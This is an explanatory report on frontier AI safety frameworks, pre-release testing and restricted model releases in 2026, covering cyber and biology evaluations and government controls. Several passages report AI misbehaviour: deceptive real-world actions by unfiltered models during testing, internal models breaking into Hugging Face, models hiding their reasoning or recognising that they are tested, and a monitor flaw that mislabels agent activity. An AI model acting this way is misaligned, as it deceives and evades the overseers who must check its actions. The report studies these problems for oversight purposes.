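OpenAI's Astra is the first real test of a framework's top level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

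On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had already been using the model. The previous Sunday, it had announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026).

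OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring among the new measures.

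The general release of Astra did not include everything the model could do. OpenAI had said before the launch that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Releasing the dangerous abilities separately from the rest of the model is a good use of staged release if the public version's restrictions work, because it gives defenders a head start without making ordinary customers wait. It protects very little if someone can get around those restrictions.

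The framework does not forbid releasing a model rated "Critical." The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. The release is therefore compatible with the framework, and outsiders can learn little from the rating alone about how safe the release was.

The rating had some effect. OpenAI tightened its controls, and it told the public about the danger almost four weeks before launch, which gave defenders some warning. It then quickly expanded the model's use. By 29 September, Astra's system card had a new appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model (OpenAI, 2026). Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also has a Critical rating, and tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute support the rating for both models.

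### How far do governments and companies agree?

The idea that every leading developer should have a framework comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep their models below them, and publish both before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

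That last promise is close to the one Anthropic made for itself and dropped in 2026. Under the Seoul text, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for enforcing them. But twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, so the summit did make publishing one a common practice.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A company that signs it must complete a safety framework at least two weeks before placing such a model on the EU market. Before the model reaches the market, the company must also give the EU's AI Office a report that sets out the risks, tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days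 later.

The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and in most cases it must use independent evaluators. It sets its own criteria for that judgement, but it must send its reasoning to an authority that can question it and has been able to act on the answers since August 2026.

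Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act behind it are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The United States has chosen a looser agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

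The accord is "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the voluntary approach as a deliberate choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

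The accord could still lead to firmer commitments. It leaves room for federal legislation, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Audits and board oversight are among the things company frameworks most often lack.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, mostly drawn from established risk management in other dangerous industries. For each of the 780 scores, they give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

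A hypothetical company that copied the practices of the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, which indicates what was already feasible.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
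| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which should be the easiest area to fix because appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific breakthrough. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Other weaknesses are harder to repair. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They used phrases like "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause.

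The researchers checked whether each commitment appeared in the text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company could still score low. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before its 2026 rewrite. The scores are better evidence of how few commitments outsiders can hold companies to than of how dangerous the companies are. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

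### Is it an advantage that companies can revise them quickly?

Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue that the technology changes too fast for law. California took a year to follow a vetoed bill with a weaker one, while Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Some of those revisions clearly helped. Readers of the February 2026 rewrite pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic corrected them within six weeks. In 2024, Anthropic replaced a fixed list of tests with a broader duty to show that a model was well short of a threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

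Revising rules quickly is an advantage only if companies do it because they have learned something. A company can also revise a rule because it is about to become inconvenient, and Anthropic made several of its changes close to when the old wording would have mattered.

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stronger security standard to a model, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from a few employees stealing the model.

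Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research. Under the earlier policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic published a sabotage report for its newest model without waiting until the policy required one.

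The company then redefined the research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner also reports that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

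Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so anyone can compare the versions. Stelling and colleagues found cases elsewhere in which companies weakened commitments without a clear justification. But outsiders need to see the evidence behind an explanation to judge it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about the risk, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind them.

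Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level it plans to pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results with an outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had already met one of its goals by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing it with the efforts of outside bounty hunters. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary.

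Rules can change quickly without being voluntary. A signatory of the EU's code can revise its framework whenever it has reason to, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. This takes very little effort when the reason is good, but a company with a bad reason has to defend it to officials who have seen the full text.

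## Can testing keep pace with the models?

A safety framework works only if someone finds out what a new model can do before many people are using it. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company won't know that the model has crossed a threshold and won't apply the extra safeguards. But good tests can take months to build, and in 2026 the leading developers have been releasing new models every few weeks or months.

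### What testers do

Testers begin by asking the developer to disable the filters that screen requests and replies, and to provide a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and anyone who gets around the refusal or steals the weights can then get the answer.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the organisation, which specialises in biological threats, tested OpenAI's model. SecureBio gave it four sets of difficult written questions and three sets of longer computer tasks, such as rebuilding a published piece of biology software from the paper describing it. Its scientists also questioned a helpful-only version by hand. The model outscored every human expert on all four sets of questions. On one set, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have,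 it scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5. In conversation, it gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, but the tasks still required human judgement.

One task was to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The helpful-only version did better than any model SecureBio had tested before, though its method would be inconvenient for a criminal. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task, so anyone who tested only that version would have missed the ability.

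Testers also need to know how well the safeguards work once they are back on. They can hire skilled people to attack the safeguards, or send the model a fixed set of requests and count the failures. After OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio sent the model harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological requests. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

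A model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. Testers check for this by giving it long tasks and searching the records for deception, cheating or attempts to get around restrictions.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for release, because no score can settle that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of general release, rated the model's biological and cyber abilities as "High" and judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A refusal rate of 66% casts doubt on that judgment but doesn't disprove it, because one dangerous answer rarely gives anyone a weapon, and OpenAI could have tightened its filters between the preview and general release. Repeating SecureBio's test on the public version would show whether it tightened them.

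### The testers and their access

Governments run two of the main testing bodies. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It evaluated GPT-5.5's cyber abilities and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testing can itself be hazardous. During one AISI evaluation, models with their filters off acted deceptively in the real world, and AISI had to notify the code-sharing platform GitHub.

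The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It leads a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in specialists from departments including defence, energy and homeland security. Government weapons scientists can compare a model's answers with classified information, which private testers cannot do. The government also has a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, so outsiders cannot check its scores.

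Private organisations do much of the remaining work. METR focuses on what models can do without human help and whether they could speed up AI research, SecureBio covers biology, and companies such as Irregular test models' hacking abilities.

None of these testers can block a release on its own. The developer decides when to invite them, which version they test and for how long. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026.

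SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It chooses its own methods, lists the model versions it had access to, and says publicly if that access was too limited. Developers see each report in advance and can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable findings. Companies cover SecureBio's costs for some projects, but the terms never depend on the result. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions secret. If a model does much worse on those than on the others, the others may have been in its training data.

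These are good rules, but they bind SecureBio and not the developer. A developer that dislikes a report can have someone else test its next model.

### The network that was supposed to last

Cyber tests have advanced quickly because the models have too. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

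That network was small and weakly defended, so the institute built harder ones. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, so a model could succeed only by discovering an unintended way in.

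AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December.

| Model | General release | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

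The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might well notice an intruder who spent 15 hours on its network, and a customer using the public version would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The result is strong evidence of the model's underlying ability, but only weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with it.

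Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the finding of a large jump with tests on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Irregular's test can therefore still measure improvement in the next model, whereas Zero Energy can measure little more once a model succeeds in every run. AISI could compare later models by speed and cost, but it will have to build a harder test to find out whether they can break into more difficult targets.

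The timing of the tests is less reassuring than their quality. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The results became public roughly two weeks after the launch, and almost three months after the general release of GPT-6 Astra. The delay did little harm because OpenAI had already given both models the "Critical" rating that the tests then supported. The delay would have mattered much more if AISI had found an ability that OpenAI had missed.

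### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Biology is harder to test because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

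Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was too small to establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

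The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. Other results also suggested that AI helped. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

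The trial could also have overstated the danger. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials and combine the separate tasks into one working process.

In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors called the result a "mid-2025 snapshot". It was slightly out of date by the time the trial ended, because participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on day 28 of the 39 days of laboratory sessions, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. The paper came out six months after the last session.

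Later models make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back, and later users will be better at getting help from them. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed some experts, as well as novices with only the internet, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. This may be partly because computer work does not require manual skill, but a beginner who can already do the planning has fewer obstacles left.

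Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give most beginners a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model in December 2026 should give it very little weight.

### Four models in seven weeks

The best tests take more than seven weeks, and a developer can release several models in that time. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the model, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks.

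| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI's access to GPT-6.2 Astra for its network test | 4 days |
| SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 | 1 week |
| Google's four releases | 7 weeks |
| Laboratory sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues | 8 weeks |
| Designing, building and securing Zero Energy | 5 months |
| From the trial's last session to publication | 6 months |

Slow experiments fall behind new models in other fields too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the lag between a model's release and the appearance of studies testing it. The median lag was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The average lag across all studies grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

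Developers can reply that they do not need to repeat every slow test for every model. If a new model does about as well as its predecessor on quick tests, the old results probably still hold. This is reasonable for a small upgrade, but the developer has to know that the upgrade is small. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which reached general release only eight weeks later, did so in every completed run.

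Quick tests can at least detect a jump like that. Once someone has built a simulated network, a model can attack it dozens of times in parallel over a few days. Developers could run such tests on every model and postpone general release when the scores rise sharply, to give testers time for slower work such as laboratory trials. A fixed waiting period would be too long for a minor upgrade and too short for a major advance.

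### When the reasoning is not written down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and testers read it to understand the model's behaviour. If a model stops producing this reasoning, extra time will not help testers recover the information. When a model deletes a file, for instance, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the task or was hiding a mistake. The reasoning may also show that the model recognised that it was being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

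This source of evidence is getting weaker. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If so, the problem is likely to grow as models improve, even if no developer wants it to.

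Some dangers are harder to test for than others. AISI could tell whether a model had broken into Zero Energy without seeing its reasoning. Deception is harder to detect, because honest and deceptive models can give the same answer. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Moving the testers inside

Testers who arrive a week before launch have only limited access to a finished model. They could learn more by working inside the company while it trains the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how these embedded evaluators could work. They would be independent of the developer but have much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually working in its offices.

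In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents doing its internal work, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. One could cause the system to mislabel the agents' activity, so that people would be less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester with access only to the model would have been very unlikely to find it.

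METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating how internal models had broken into the company Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Working on site is of limited use if the company still decides which records investigators can open. There was also so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

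In September 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check that Anthropic was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Anthropic has so far completed a short pilot, and the program it has promised is much larger. That program would be most valuable if the evaluators could examine whatever they think is important.

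Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Banks have had to solve many of the practical problems. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. For one year after supervising a bank, certain senior examiners in the United States may not take paid work from it. Similar rules would help an AI company worried that an evaluator will join a competitor and take its secrets.

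METR lacks the authority of a bank examiner. An examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner at will, whereas METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

Charnock and colleagues try to make up for some of this with terms that both sides would accept in advance. Their main recommendations are:

- Evaluators should examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models show signs of deception or cheating at any point in development.
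- They should see what employees doing similar work can see, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request for more.
- The work should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months.
- The company may remove sensitive information from a report but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator should say whether the missing parts affect the conclusions.
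- A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send the worst of them to the government.

A permanent team would ease the shortage of time. Its members would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived, and could test early versions during training instead of waiting for a launch candidate. They could also check whether a repair had worked. But few organisations are qualified to do this, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that those few may have to take staff away from pre-release testing. Until there are more evaluators, companies with embedded teams could get closer scrutiny while others get less.

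Companies also have an incentive to keep evaluators out, because those that invite them in risk bad publicity and legal trouble that the others avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to reassure developers, including a chance to correct factual errors and publish a response. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These would defeat the purpose of the evaluation, because companies would be most tempted to use them when the findings were worst. A legal duty on every frontier developer would address the unfairness better, and Amodei wants governments to impose one.

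### Who decides what testers may see?

Governments can also keep a tester out. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. The explanation, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "Because they're American companies". President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

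The American government has a fair claim to see a model early if it could threaten national security, and it may not want to share its findings with even a close ally. But it could test the model at the same time as Britain's AISI. Asking AISI to wait cuts testing time that is already too short, and if the developer does not delay its launch, AISI may get the model only after the public does.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried an 11 October report that American developers could again give AISI early access. A month later, AISI was running GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy. A single request from Washington had been enough to interrupt such work because AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, and the companies had little reason to defy their own government.

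The second dispute began inside OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

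The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still reveal more than company policy allows, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge what happened without knowing what information was involved and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

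Whichever account is right, the dispute matters for embedded evaluators because they depend heavily on conversation. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators things informally that they would not put in a formal document, including concerns they have not raised with management. Employees will be much less willing to talk if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. Any agreement on what evaluators may ask should therefore also specify what employees are allowed to tell them.

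## What happened when powerful models were held back in 2026?

Testers get more time only if someone holds the model back. Developers and the US government repeatedly held models back in 2026, mainly because they feared the models would help people break into computer systems. The table leaves out the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's launch.

| Model | Who restricted it | Authority | How long | What changed before wider access |
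|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own control of the model | From 7 April, with no plan for general release | Anthropic built stronger safeguards and put them on a newer model, Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export-control law | 12 June to 1 July, with some access to Mythos 5 after 26 June | A new filter, government tests and promises from Anthropic |
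| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | 26 June to 9 July | More government tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | Its own control of the model | Still restricted on 28 October | – |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic | Its own control of the models | From November, until its misuse filters improve | – |

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It set up a restricted programme instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the programme, describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had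 been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

Anthropic said it withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It also said it expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same level soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to find its flaws first.

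Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

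No law required any of this. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials but made the decision itself. Most of the launch partners were large American technology companies, which made sense because so many people depend on their software. But this arrangement left a commercial supplier to decide whose systems to protect first.

On 2 June, Anthropic widened the programme. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

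Anthropic said general release still had to wait for highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. One week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the strongest protections Anthropic had ever applied, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The new protections may have been nearly ready on 2 June, and companies rarely announce a product a week early, but anyone who relied on that day's statement would have expected a much longer wait.

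### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Mythos Preview also alarmed the White House. In May, officials drafted an executive order that would let developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before wider release. President Trump called off the signing at the last minute. "I think it gets in the way," he told reporters, referring to America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the draft, cites a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had spoken to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that federal review could slow innovation and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory.

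Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* found it almost identical to the draft, except that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary form, while others pushed for a mandatory one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). One early commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

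The rules on releases are in section 3 of the order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model is to the threshold.

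Section 3(b) also required officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

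The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, not when the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners-only stage may last, and it does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming or ask for more time.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from Congress, and that the order invokes none.

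The disclaimer covers only section 3. Under section 5, federal departments keep the powers other laws give them, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order against the government in court. Following the framework therefore does not protect a developer from an agency that has its own powers.

Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and repairs distributed, and it aims to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

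### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the two models it had released that Tuesday. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

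The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to a hosted model was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain, partly because a user who sends a request and reads the reply never receives the model. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet he barred every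 foreign national.

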